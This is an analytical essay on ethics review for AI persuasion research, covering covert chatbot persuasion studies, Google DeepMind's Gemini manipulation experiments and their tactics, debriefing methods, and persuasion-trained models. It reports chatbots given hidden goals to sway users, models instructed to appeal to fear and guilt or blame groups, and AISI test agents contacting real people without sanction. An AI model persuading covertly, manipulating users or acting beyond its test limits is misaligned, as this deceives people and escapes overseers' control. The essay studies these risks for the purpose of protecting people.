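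The covert group was also slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a company that tried harder to persuade users would be easier to catch.

### Consent, alerts and an exemption

Participants gave informed consent at the start of the first survey. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid, and that there was "the possibility of exposure to persuasive information". They withheld the topic and the chatbot's instructions, which were headed "Private confidential goals". Software alerted the team immediately to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that someone could respond. The Zurich team checked what its accounts wrote but not how people reacted.

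The review boards of Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt, but Velez and colleagues do not name the exemption. The one for benign behavioural interventions seems the most likely, but it fits badly. Eight weeks is far longer than the single day the federal advisory committee had in mind, and it isn't clear that participants who were warned about persuasive information had agreed to be left uninformed. Coefficient Giving, a private funder, paid for the research, so the universities may have had more freedom to apply their own rules.

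The exemption is harder to understand for a pilot test that the team ran on the same platform in July 2026. The researchers paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with one of two versions of the chatbot, assigned at random. One version gave a balanced account of how social media affects mental health. The other argued that the effects were good, did not mention risks unless asked, and steered web searches towards favourable evidence. The researchers told this version to drop the argument if a user showed distress.

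The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. After eight weeks, people who had used it were still somewhat less likely to believe that scientists consider social media harmful. The difference was no longer detectable at the final survey, about nine weeks after the pilot ended. In the meantime, a parent could have relied on the chatbot's advice when deciding whether to let a child join a social network. The paper's ethics statement does not mention a debriefing.

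### Is general consent enough?

The two experiments concealed different things, so the chatbot study was not simply a more open version of the one on Reddit.

| What people knew | Reddit users | Covert group in the chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| They were in a study | No | Yes |
| An AI was writing to them | No | Yes |
| Someone would try to change their mind | Yes, they had asked for it | Only as a possibility |
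| The topic of the persuasion | Yes, they chose it | No |

The Reddit users had agreed to persuasion but not to research. The chatbot's users had agreed to research, and only vaguely to persuasion.

A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's article applies the philosopher Sissela Bok's discussion of secrets such as war plans to vague consent. A government can't ask the public to approve a particular war plan without revealing it, but it can ask whether war plans in general should be secret. Similarly, a researcher can ask people to accept a type of concealment without spoiling the experiment. Patients in drug trials have long agreed not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo.

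Those patients do know which drug the trial is testing and what its side effects may be. "Persuasive information" is much vaguer. A participant could take it to mean campaign material in her search results, and not expect the assistant answering her questions to have a hidden aim. The researchers could have told her that the chatbot itself might try to influence her opinions without saying so, and named the subjects on which it would not. That would have kept UBI secret while giving her a much better idea of what she was agreeing to.

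The general warning was probably adequate for the UBI experiment. The chatbot added a sentence or two about a public policy, and a participant who later learned the whole story would have little to regret. The warning was not adequate for the social media pilot, because someone who agrees to see persuasive information has not obviously agreed to let an assistant withhold information about risks when she asks about mental health. What general consent can cover depends on the subject of the hidden persuasion, and a board can judge that only if it sees the instructions.

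### Does realism require having no consent?

The chatbot study refutes the strongest form of the Zurich team's argument for doing without consent, which is that researchers can study covert persuasion realistically only on people who don't know they are in a study. Velez and colleagues hid the persuasion attempt inside weeks of everyday conversation with people who had signed up for the study. Their results do support the Zurich team's complaint that surveys can mislead, since one survey chat moved people ten times as much as eight weeks of ordinary use.

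The warning may have reduced the effect by making participants suspicious, and Velez and colleagues list it among the study's limitations. It can't have made participants immune to persuasion, because people who had the open conversation received the same warning and still changed their views a good deal. But it may have made them quicker to notice an odd remark about UBI, and the experiment can't show how much difference that made. Without the warning, the effect might have been somewhat larger than 0.034, though probably still far below 0.36.

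The Zurich team also wanted to know how well an AI persuades people who take it for a human. Researchers can study much of this with consent too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, leaving participants unsure whether their partner was a person or a machine. A similar study could test invented life stories if the consent form said that some partners might not be who they claimed to be.

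Researchers who use individual consent forms can't reproduce a community whose members trust one another and suspect nothing. The reader who cited Bok suggested that the team could have asked the forum's members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive posts for research, or started its own forum with rules that allowed such posts. The reader expected the members to say no and a new forum to attract too few people. The experiment might then never have happened, and researchers would have learned less about how AI accounts blend into online groups. But the chance that people will refuse is a reason to ask them first.

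## How would a reviewer examine a real manipulation study?

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of its Gemini 3 Pro model. Akbulut and colleagues set out to manipulate paid participants, running nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The appendices reproduce much of what participants read, so an outsider can attempt the kind of review a board would do. Before judging the protections, a reviewer would have to work out what happened to the participants and what the researchers hid from them.

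### What happened to the participants

In each country, the researchers ran one experiment each on public policy, personal finance and health. They recruited participants from crowd-working platforms, which pay people for small online tasks. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much they supported a policy or how they would split $1,000 between two funds. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups of roughly equal size.

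The control group read a set of cards that favoured one side. The other two groups had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In the covert-goal group, the researchers gave the model only this goal and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. In the told-to-manipulate group, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. They later searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and "othering and maligning" (attaching bad traits or unfair blame to a group).

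Everyone then gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it, one free and one involving money. The free action was something like signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial adviser. In the policy experiments, people could donate part of a guaranteed bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group that shared their view. In the finance experiments, they could stake an extra bonus on their chosen investment strategy. In the health experiments, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

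The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on changing sides cover only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot.

| Outcome | Cards only | Covert goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
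| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did. For the choices about money, only the finance results were statistically significant. On health, the covert-goal version did no better than the cards. The researchers suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics made it repetitive, and that the health cards were unusually persuasive because they looked like customer reviews.

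Compared with giving the model only a covert goal, telling it to manipulate made a significant difference in just three of twelve comparisons, two of them on health. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with fewer changes of belief, while blaming a group correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences, since the model may have resorted to fear when a participant was already resisting.

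The participants were still exposed to manipulation, whether or not it worked. In the policy group whose AI was told to manipulate, about 30% of replies contained manipulative tactics and each person had at least five exchanges, so participants read at least 1.5 manipulative replies on average. That figure is rough because another AI model did the counting. That model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but matched human judgements only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases.

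### What the researchers made up

The researchers hid the chatbot's aim from everyone who talked to it. They also deceived the control group, who never met a chatbot.

| Subject | Cover story | What did not exist | False source given for the control group's cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A project with local civic non-profits | The non-profits that would receive the donations | Top Google Search results |
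| Finance | A trial of an AI investment platform | Both funds, and the "Historical Market Replay" that would decide what a staked bonus earned | Financial analysts |
| Health | A trial of an AI health platform | The supplements, with their effects and side effects | Focus groups |

The researchers also barred participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could look up the non-profits. They do not say whether people who asked for a financial or health adviser got to speak to one.

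Some of these inventions protected participants, who could not lose savings in an imaginary fund or fall ill from an imaginary supplement. The researchers used their most aggressive prompts only in simulated conversations between two models, which no participant would read. An internal committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. The final debriefing consisted of a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

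The paper and its appendices do not include the wording of the consent form, the rules for excluding people, the terms for withdrawing or the basic rate of pay. A board would need all four before it could approve the study. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run such a study, and these may fill some of the gaps.

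### Is the deception necessary?

A reviewer should ask this about each deception separately. The invented supplements have no good substitute, because with real ones the lab would have used a chatbot to persuade people to take them. The non-profits would be easier to replace. Hackenburg and colleagues used real petitions and a real charity in their British experiments, but the people who signed ended up on a campaign's mailing list, so an invented non-profit may do less harm.

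The false market replay seems the least necessary. The researchers modelled their funds on realistic ones, so they could probably have built a working replay from past market data and paid people what their strategy earned.

The lab needs a different justification for instructing the chatbot to manipulate people. Comparing the two chatbot groups was a sensible way to find out whether manipulative tactics add anything to ordinary one-sided argument. Since they often added little, a follow-up study needs a better reason to use them. Google DeepMind could fairly reply that a newer model might manipulate more skilfully. A reviewer could accept this and still ask the lab to drop appeals to guilt and fear, which are likely to upset people and showed no sign of making the model more persuasive.

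The lab also probably did not need to keep participants completely unsuspecting. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) warned participants in the consent statement that information in the study might not be accurate. In their first two experiments, a chatbot still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 12 to 14 points out of 100. They did not test how large the effect would have been without the warning, but it was large enough to measure with it. Google DeepMind may have used a similar warning, but if it did not, a reviewer should ask for one.

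### Could the harm last?

The study used fictional non-profits but real policies, so a participant could leave with a changed opinion on whether the police should use live facial recognition. Earlier research found that more than a third of a chatbot's effect on political opinions can remain after a month. Akbulut and colleagues report opinions only from a single session, before the debriefing, so their results can't show how much of the change lasted.

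Some of the tactics could have lasting effects that a policy rating would not measure. Someone may still believe that a certain group is to blame long after forgetting the argument about farm subsidies. Another of the eight tactics encourages people to doubt the news media and others around them, and that doubt could spread to subjects the chatbot never mentioned.

The finance experiments used hypothetical money, but they could affect participants' real savings. After fixing their strategy, participants could ask for a professional adviser to help them apply it to their own savings, and 618 of the 3,309 did. If the chatbot had talked one of them into the riskier fund, which could lose 25% or more in a bad year, the debriefing had to persuade them to reconsider before they moved any money. Similarly, one of the invented remedies for inflammation was a new synthetic compound with unknown side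 effects. A participant who came to prefer it might later be more willing to take a real product like it.

These risks are probably low for most people after one short conversation. A reviewer could check by asking the lab to contact a sample of participants a month later. But approval of this study shouldn't become a precedent for the next one. King writes that the company is exploring how to test manipulation ethically on deeply held personal beliefs, and watching a video may not restore a person's faith or family loyalty once it has been shaken.

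### Who is vulnerable?

Akbulut and colleagues do not report screening anyone out for illness, debt or distress. In their health experiments, participants chose to discuss whichever of sleep, digestion or inflammation concerned them most. This made the task more engaging, but it also matched people with the subject on which they were most likely to want help.

Random assignment causes a similar problem in the policy experiments. One of the three American topics was whether people should have to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. About 150 Americans would have discussed it with the chatbot that was told to manipulate. According to one of the control group's cards, Medicaid insures nearly a quarter of the population. If the sample resembled the country, 30 or more people may have faced appeals to fear or guilt about their own health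 insurance. In India, one topic was whether gig workers should have the rights of employees, and the researchers put it to people they had recruited from crowd-working platforms.

The researchers measured several things that might make participants easier to exploit, including their understanding of interest and inflation, attitude to financial risk and trust in AI. However, they asked these questions after the conversation, too late to use the answers to protect them. A short screening survey a few days before the conversation would solve this without revealing the study's purpose.

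A reviewer would pay particular attention to participants' trust in AI. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age, race and political views had no reliable link to how easily people were persuaded. A board that looked only for the usual vulnerable groups would therefore miss some of the people most open to a chatbot's influence.

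Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to make commitments on both policy and health, whether or not money was involved. This doesn't show that Indians were more susceptible to AI, because Akbulut and colleagues combined the chatbot groups with the control group for this comparison. Indian participants may have been more willing to agree to a researcher's request, or more worried about losing paid work if they refused. A reviewer who doesn't know Indian crowd work should consult someone who does.

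### Is the pay fair?

A reviewer would compare the basic rate with what similar work pays in each country and ask whether participants received the money they had been promised. In the policy and health experiments, at least 822 people agreed to give up part of a bonus for a non-profit or a supplement that did not exist. Akbulut and colleagues do not report whether the lab deducted that money or paid every bonus in full. If the lab deducted it, the participants on whom the deception worked best also earned the least.

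The finance bonus is harder to settle because the market replay that would have decided it never ran. At least 1,930 people staked money on that replay after reading that their stake could double, stay the same or lose half its value. The simplest fair rule would be to pay each of them as if the stake had doubled. The sums were small, at a dollar per person in America and a pound in Britain.

The Indian version needs correcting before anyone can check whether it is fair. The extra bonus is ₹180 in the main text but ₹60 in the appendix instructions. Those instructions also say that participants could lose "part or all" of the stake, while the payout table beside them shows a maximum loss of half. If Indian participants saw this version, they were choosing a gamble with contradictory terms.

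### Can people withdraw?

Participants in nearly all research may leave at any time, but this right protects them less in a manipulation study because people can only object to what they notice. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. The participants readily spotted obvious problems such as false authority or prying questions, but they often missed flattery and other tactics that resembled ordinary politeness, especially if they relied on AI and doubted their own judgement.

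The ratings in Google DeepMind's study are consistent with this. In the finance experiments, participants rated how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average rating was 3.82 out of 5 in the told-to-manipulate group and 3.80 in the covert-goal group, so these participants had no obvious reason to leave.

Other features of the design may have made leaving harder. Each conversation had to run for at least five exchanges, and people who depend on online tasks may fear losing their pay if they stop early. Costello and colleagues let participants end the conversation with a button that appeared after their second message, and Google DeepMind could have done the same. The ban on leaving the browser window also stopped participants from looking things up, which is an ordinary defence against manipulation, so it may have made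 the chatbot seem more persuasive than it would be in daily life.

People who left early would also have missed the debriefing, which came last. The reviewer should require the lab to pay them for the time they spent and send them the debriefing through the recruitment platform.

### Does debriefing work?

Google DeepMind's quiz could show that participants had understood the debriefing, but not that their opinions had returned to where they started. Akbulut and colleagues report no rating afterwards.

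Costello and colleagues took that measurement. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. Both versions were allowed to invent evidence.

The participants who had heard the case for their theory then had a two-stage debriefing. First, they read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that had the whole transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and was instructed to rebut each false claim. The table shows the average change in belief, in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

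| Chatbot | Rise after it argued for the theory | Fall after the debriefing | Final belief compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 19.2 | 5.8 lower |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.4 | 3.2 lower |

One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. The correction also reversed the effect in the fourth experiment, which used newer models from four companies.

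This is good evidence that a tailored correction can work straight away, and the method is practical because no researcher has to read thousands of transcripts before participants go home. It is weaker evidence that the correction lasts. Participants gave their final rating immediately afterwards, and some of the false belief could return if the correction faded faster than the original arguments. Every participant who had heard the case for a theory also received both stages of the debriefing, so the results can't show whether the written notice would have been enough, or how many people gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

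The final rating covered only the theory the participant had discussed. In the first experiment, hearing the case for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others and increased trust in AI. Costello and colleagues do not report checking whether the debriefing reversed either change.

The debriefing method from the conspiracy-theory study would need some changes before it suited Google DeepMind's study. Nearly all the conspiracy theories were false, so it did no harm that people ended up believing them less than they had at the start. A policy on farm subsidies isn't true or false in that way. If a correction left people five points more opposed to the policy than they were before the study, the lab would again have changed their views without being asked. The debriefing should aim to return people to their earlier view, and showing them their first rating might help.

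There may also be few false claims to correct. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, partly by picking out suggestive facts and omitting their context. Google DeepMind gave its covert-goal chatbot a similar instruction not to deceive, yet 46% of the people who began on the other side of a policy question changed sides. A list of false claims would do little for them, because they need to see the arguments for the other side. The control group's cards already included six arguments for each side of every policy, so the researchers could have ended the session by showing everyone the six cards for the side opposite the chatbot's.

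A reviewer could reasonably approve the study if it had a debriefing of that kind, full payment and better screening. The conversations were short, the products could not hurt anyone, and the company learns something useful about a model it sells to the public. The lab should also ask participants for one more rating after the debriefing to check whether it worked, which would take only a few seconds.

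### A harm that debriefing may not undo

A correction gives people a reason to drop a false belief. But people can be attached to a chatbot without holding any false belief, so there may be nothing to correct.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes randomised trials with 3,532 people, including four weeks of repeated conversations. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to increase or decrease how much it tried to form a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions appealed to people at first, but over the four weeks their appeal declined while signs of attachment grew. These versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 percentage points. In a talk titled *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen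 (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes the pattern as similar to addiction, because people wanted more of something they enjoyed less.

Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the strongest effect, so a lab could not keep participants safe simply by avoiding the extreme setting. People who felt more distress at being separated from the chatbot were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship later. This evidence is limited because people may not act on their stated intentions, and one behavioural sign of attachment, how often people said goodbye, showed no significant difference on average. But it gives a reviewer reason to doubt that one explanation at the end would be adequate, since a participant could learn exactly how the researchers had tuned the chatbot and still miss it.

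The other protections also weaken in a study like this. Participants who become attached may be less willing to use their right to withdraw, and the end of the study could itself cause distress. A reviewer could ask the lab to measure attachment every week and stop a participant's conversations if their attachment passed an agreed level. The lab could also reduce the conversations gradually and contact participants a month or two later to offer help to anyone struggling.

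Google DeepMind's participants had a single conversation, so attachment was not a serious risk for them. But Akbulut and colleagues say future research on manipulation may need to cover settings such as companionship and romance. Before approving a large study in these settings, a board should ask the lab to run a small pilot and follow its participants for some months after their last conversation.

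## Which risks does participant protection miss?

A persuasion study can harm no participants and still put other people at risk. It may produce a more persuasive model, or an AI agent may approach people who never joined the study. Review boards mainly protect participants, and in the United States the Common Rule discourages them from considering most other risks.

### Why boards set long-range effects aside

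Section 46.111(a)(2) of the rule requires a board to decide whether the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. But the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", according to the eCFR, the US government's online copy of its regulations.

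SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, defended this limit in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), arguing that such effects are speculative and often depend on a chain of later events. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. Publishing the results might stigmatise these families, which the committee regards as a direct harm that a board should try to reduce. The results might also lead a government to put such families under surveillance, but the committee considers this too remote for a board to weigh.

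In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) trace this narrow focus to medical experiments on vulnerable people, which led many reviewers to concentrate on the participant. There are also practical arguments for it. A board of doctors and psychologists has no special skill in forecasting elections. And a board that could refuse a study because of its political consequences could block findings its members disliked.

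But the limit makes the board's reasoning lopsided. A board can count the importance of learning how AI persuades people in a study's favor, but it is not allowed to count against the study the chance that someone will use that knowledge to run a disinformation campaign.

### What elicitation leaves behind

This matters most for elicitation, because researchers then try to make a model as persuasive as they can. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in three experiments on 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants discussed political issues with a chatbot for nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. They then used another model to check 466,769 factual claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

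Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting raised it by as much as 27%. A chatbot told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the chatbot information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

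These gains usually came with a loss of accuracy, as the table shows in percentage points. The reward model is a second model trained to predict which reply would shift a person's belief the most.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses each reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on about 9,000 successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
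| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |

To estimate what a chatbot designed for maximum persuasion could do, Hackenburg and colleagues picked the 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and nearly 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

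The false claims seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The total number of claims mattered more. So a lab probably can't make a persuasion-trained model harmless just by stopping it from lying.

Little of this would trouble a board that considered only the participants. They had agreed to take part, could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, and received a debriefing. An ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, MIT's committee on experiments with human subjects, and a Research Assurance board at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reviewed the research. The paper's ethics statement names all three but does not specify whether any of them considered what should happen to the trained models.

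### Who decides what happens to the model?

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use these techniques to build highly persuasive systems without the safeguards that commercial developers add, and could then promote radical political or religious ideas. They nevertheless put all their code and replication materials on a public website.

Publishing was not obviously a mistake. The study gave governments early warning that safeguards on the largest models would not be enough, and other researchers need the materials to check the results. The method is also simple enough that a competent engineer could rebuild it from the description. The method added only about 0.6 points on average to models that commercial developers had already trained for conversation, though the researchers think a less restricted version would do better.

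A reviewer could still decide separately how to handle each thing such a project produces. The paper can usually appear in full. Conversations paired with people's opinions before and after are harder for a propagandist to replace, because producing them means paying thousands of people, so the team could share them only with researchers who apply. For the trained models, the reviewer could ask for a named person who controls access, a record of who has used them, and a date for deleting them. Outside services complicate this. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the finished model was on OpenAI's computers, where a university committee has no authority.

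These decisions are harder inside an AI company because the model has commercial uses. A system that predicts which reply will change someone's mind about taxation could be adapted to predict which reply will stop a customer from cancelling a subscription. Someone outside the product team should therefore decide whether anyone may reuse it. The lab's safety framework may not settle this, because its thresholds concern severe harm and a small experimental model could fall well below them.

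An American board could reasonably ask how the trained model will be stored and who will have access to it, despite the limit on considering long-range effects. The model already exists when the study ends, and the researchers control who can use it. By contrast, if a political campaign reads the paper and changes its tactics, that is an effect of applying knowledge. A cautious board might answer that any harm from the model still depends on a future thief or customer. SACHRP's test, which is based on how directly a harm follows from the research, does not clearly support either view.

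### People outside the test

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test, including attempts at persuasion, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting harm.

These people were probably not research subjects under the American definition, which doesn't govern a British institute but is a useful guide. The definition has included the words "about whom" since 1981, as *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* shows, and AISI was studying its agents' technical abilities, not the people they contacted. Asking those people afterwards whether they had been harmed would not make them subjects either, because SACHRP does not generally count information gathered solely to assess someone's exposure to risk as research.

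On the other side, for trials that assign whole groups or communities to a treatment, SACHRP recommended in 2016 that everyone exposed to the treatment count as a subject, including people from whom the researchers collect no data. But researchers in those trials expose people on purpose, which AISI did not do.

Someone should have a duty to protect these people, whether or not they were subjects. SACHRP calls such people "non-subjects" and recommends that boards try to reduce direct, foreseeable risks to them that are more than minimal. The committee points to the Tuskegee study, after which the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis because the men's infections went untreated.

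If an agent's message harms a stranger, the harm is about as direct as research harm can be. AISI had not anticipated what its agents did, so a board might not have foreseen it either, but evaluators can foresee it now. However, SACHRP's advice covers boards that are already reviewing research on people. A test of an agent's technical skills has no participants, so its designers would have no reason to send it to a board.

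AISI contacted the people affected, which is the closest equivalent to a debriefing for people who never joined a study. It also plans an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The changes it has announced are technical, such as tighter control of internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Technical controls are the right place to start, because no committee can stop a message as an agent sends it. But an ethics reviewer could usefully ask before a test whom the agent might contact and how the lab would find and inform those people afterwards. For that to happen, the lab would have to submit such tests for review even when they have no participants.

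### Stanford's review of risks to society

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, is one attempt to review what boards leave out. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Researchers who apply for a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI must submit a statement, usually a page or more long, about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They receive no money until the review is complete.

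Researchers describe the main risks in the first part of the statement. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design applies those principles. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants tended to name a problem and then argue that it was unlikely. The instructions also ask applicants to consider what would happen if a company outside their control replicated the work, which is a good question for anyone who trains a model to persuade.

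The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics from different fields then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. The panel can clear a project, ask the researchers to respond, or as a last resort recommend against funding. The institute makes the final decision.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked for a further response on 16, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. In a survey of the smaller projects' lead researchers, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and every respondent was willing to go through it again.

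These results are encouraging but not strong evidence that the review reduces harm. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered the survey, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. In follow-up interviews with 16 researchers, four could name something specific they had changed, though one of them had changed the project's main research question.

The panel also accepted some modest promises. One team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The team satisfied the panel partly by promising to explain its privacy protections in every paper. A similar promise from a persuasion team would not stop someone from copying its model.

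Stanford HAI (2024) reports that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, and deliberate misuse had come up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use its tool to develop poisons. The researchers offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted them to do more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the team concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and the people running the review began to develop their own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Persuasion researchers face much the same problem, since a system they build to measure a danger can also be used to cause it.

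### What the review would need inside a company

Microsoft Research set up an ethics review in 2013 that considers communities and societies as well as individuals, and it partly inspired a similar review at Stanford. Margaret Levi, a founder of the Stanford review, said in a Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences Q&A that the group was eager to work with firms.

Company researchers don't usually compete for grants, so a company would first need some other approval that it could make conditional on the review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest approval to hire staff or interns. For persuasion research, approval for computing time might work better, since a team would have to request it before training the model.

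The panel would also need more independence than it has at Stanford, where the institute that awards the money can overrule it. In a company, the executive with the final say might also be responsible for selling the model. Some panel members should therefore come from outside the company, and the executive should have to give written reasons for overruling the panel.

Stanford checks on each project once a year through the researchers' report to their funder. A lab may replace its model several times a year, so the panel would need to review the project again whenever a change made the model more persuasive or gave an agent access to more people.

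David Magnus, another of the founders, calls scale the biggest challenge, because reviewing 4,000 proposals is very different from reviewing 40. A lab could limit the number by sending the panel only projects that train a model to persuade people or let an agent contact outsiders. But someone has to select them, and Facebook's review process showed how much can depend on who decides which projects are routine.

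### Does this invite censorship?

Krylov and Tanzman (2023), in *Critical Social Justice Subverts Scientific Publishing*, regard the Stanford review as a step towards censorship. They argue that "harm" is so vague that a panel could use it to reject almost any research. They give the example of Krylov's own field, computational chemistry, which could improve solar energy and put people in the coal industry out of work. They also quote the writer Jonathan Rauch, who argues that nobody can predict the effects of research. He says authorities that suppressed research to prevent social harm have consistently been wrong, from the Church's campaign against the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun to the US government's obstruction of research on gun violence.

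The panel mainly asks researchers for a plan to reduce risks. In its first year, it raised new risks on most of the smaller projects and still supported every proposal. Krylov and Tanzman write that research would lose its funding if the panel anticipated harm, which partly misdescribes the process.

That record doesn't fully answer the objection, because the panel can still recommend against funding, and researchers may drop an awkward topic to avoid having to defend it. Bernstein and colleagues admit that panel members are naturally inclined to act as reviewers instead of coaches.

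Rauch's argument about prediction is a strong objection to a panel judging how a finding will affect politics in ten years, but a much weaker one to a panel asking who can use a persuasive model now, because the researchers can answer that without forecasting.

Inside a company, commercial censorship is probably a greater danger than political censorship. Managers could cite harm to society to justify stopping a study that would show their own chatbot manipulating the company's customers. A company could reduce this danger by letting the panel set conditions on how researchers store and release a persuasive model, but not suppress findings about a product already on sale.

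## What do the labs disclose about their reviews?

AI companies rarely have to publish the result of an ethics review, so outsiders mostly learn about one from a sentence or two in the methods section of a research paper. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) says researchers should report there whether an independent body reviewed the study before they collected any data, along with the body's name, its decision, and the protocol number. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, also wants reviewing bodies to include community representatives and people who know research ethics, and to exclude anyone who stands to gain financially from the results.

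The protocol number makes the rest of the disclosure easier to check, because anyone who has it can ask the board whether the approval exists and which study it covers. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), for example, gives Harvard approval numbers for three of its studies. For the fourth, it gives the number that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already published for a 2025 trial. A reader who notices the match can infer that the fourth study relies on the earlier approval.

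A paper with no such statement is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody reviewed the study, or a board approved it and the researchers didn't mention this. A reviewer may also have found the study exempt, or it may have had no human participants. "No review disclosed" therefore describes only the paper, and showing that no review took place would require further evidence.

### Three reviewing bodies compared

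The table compares what researchers have disclosed about the bodies that reviewed their studies at two companies and one public institute.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI, with MIT | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing body | Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee | WCG, a commercial review board | Research Assurance Board |
| Independence | Inside the company, chaired by outside academics | A separate company that reviews studies for a fee | Inside the institute |
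| Can it refuse a study? | Probably, since it approves them, but it is unclear whether managers can overrule it | Yes, like other US review boards | Probably, since it approves them |
| Work it is known to have covered | Experiments on recruited participants, including the manipulation study | The 2025 trial of chatbot use and well-being | Persuasion experiments on recruited participants |
| Protocol number | Published for some studies, but missing from the manipulation study's ethics statement | Published | Missing from the petition study's ethics statement |

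The table omits Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the leading Chinese labs. Their absence does not indicate whether they review their studies. The question applies at least to Anthropic, which ran a large persuasion study in 2024.

### Google DeepMind's own committee

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee as run within Google DeepMind but "staffed/chaired by academics from outside the company". The committee approved the paper's experiment, in which 4,952 people played a game about sharing a common resource. An earlier DeepMind paper, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, uses the same words. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran the manipulation study, call the committee an internal review board "chaired by independent academics".

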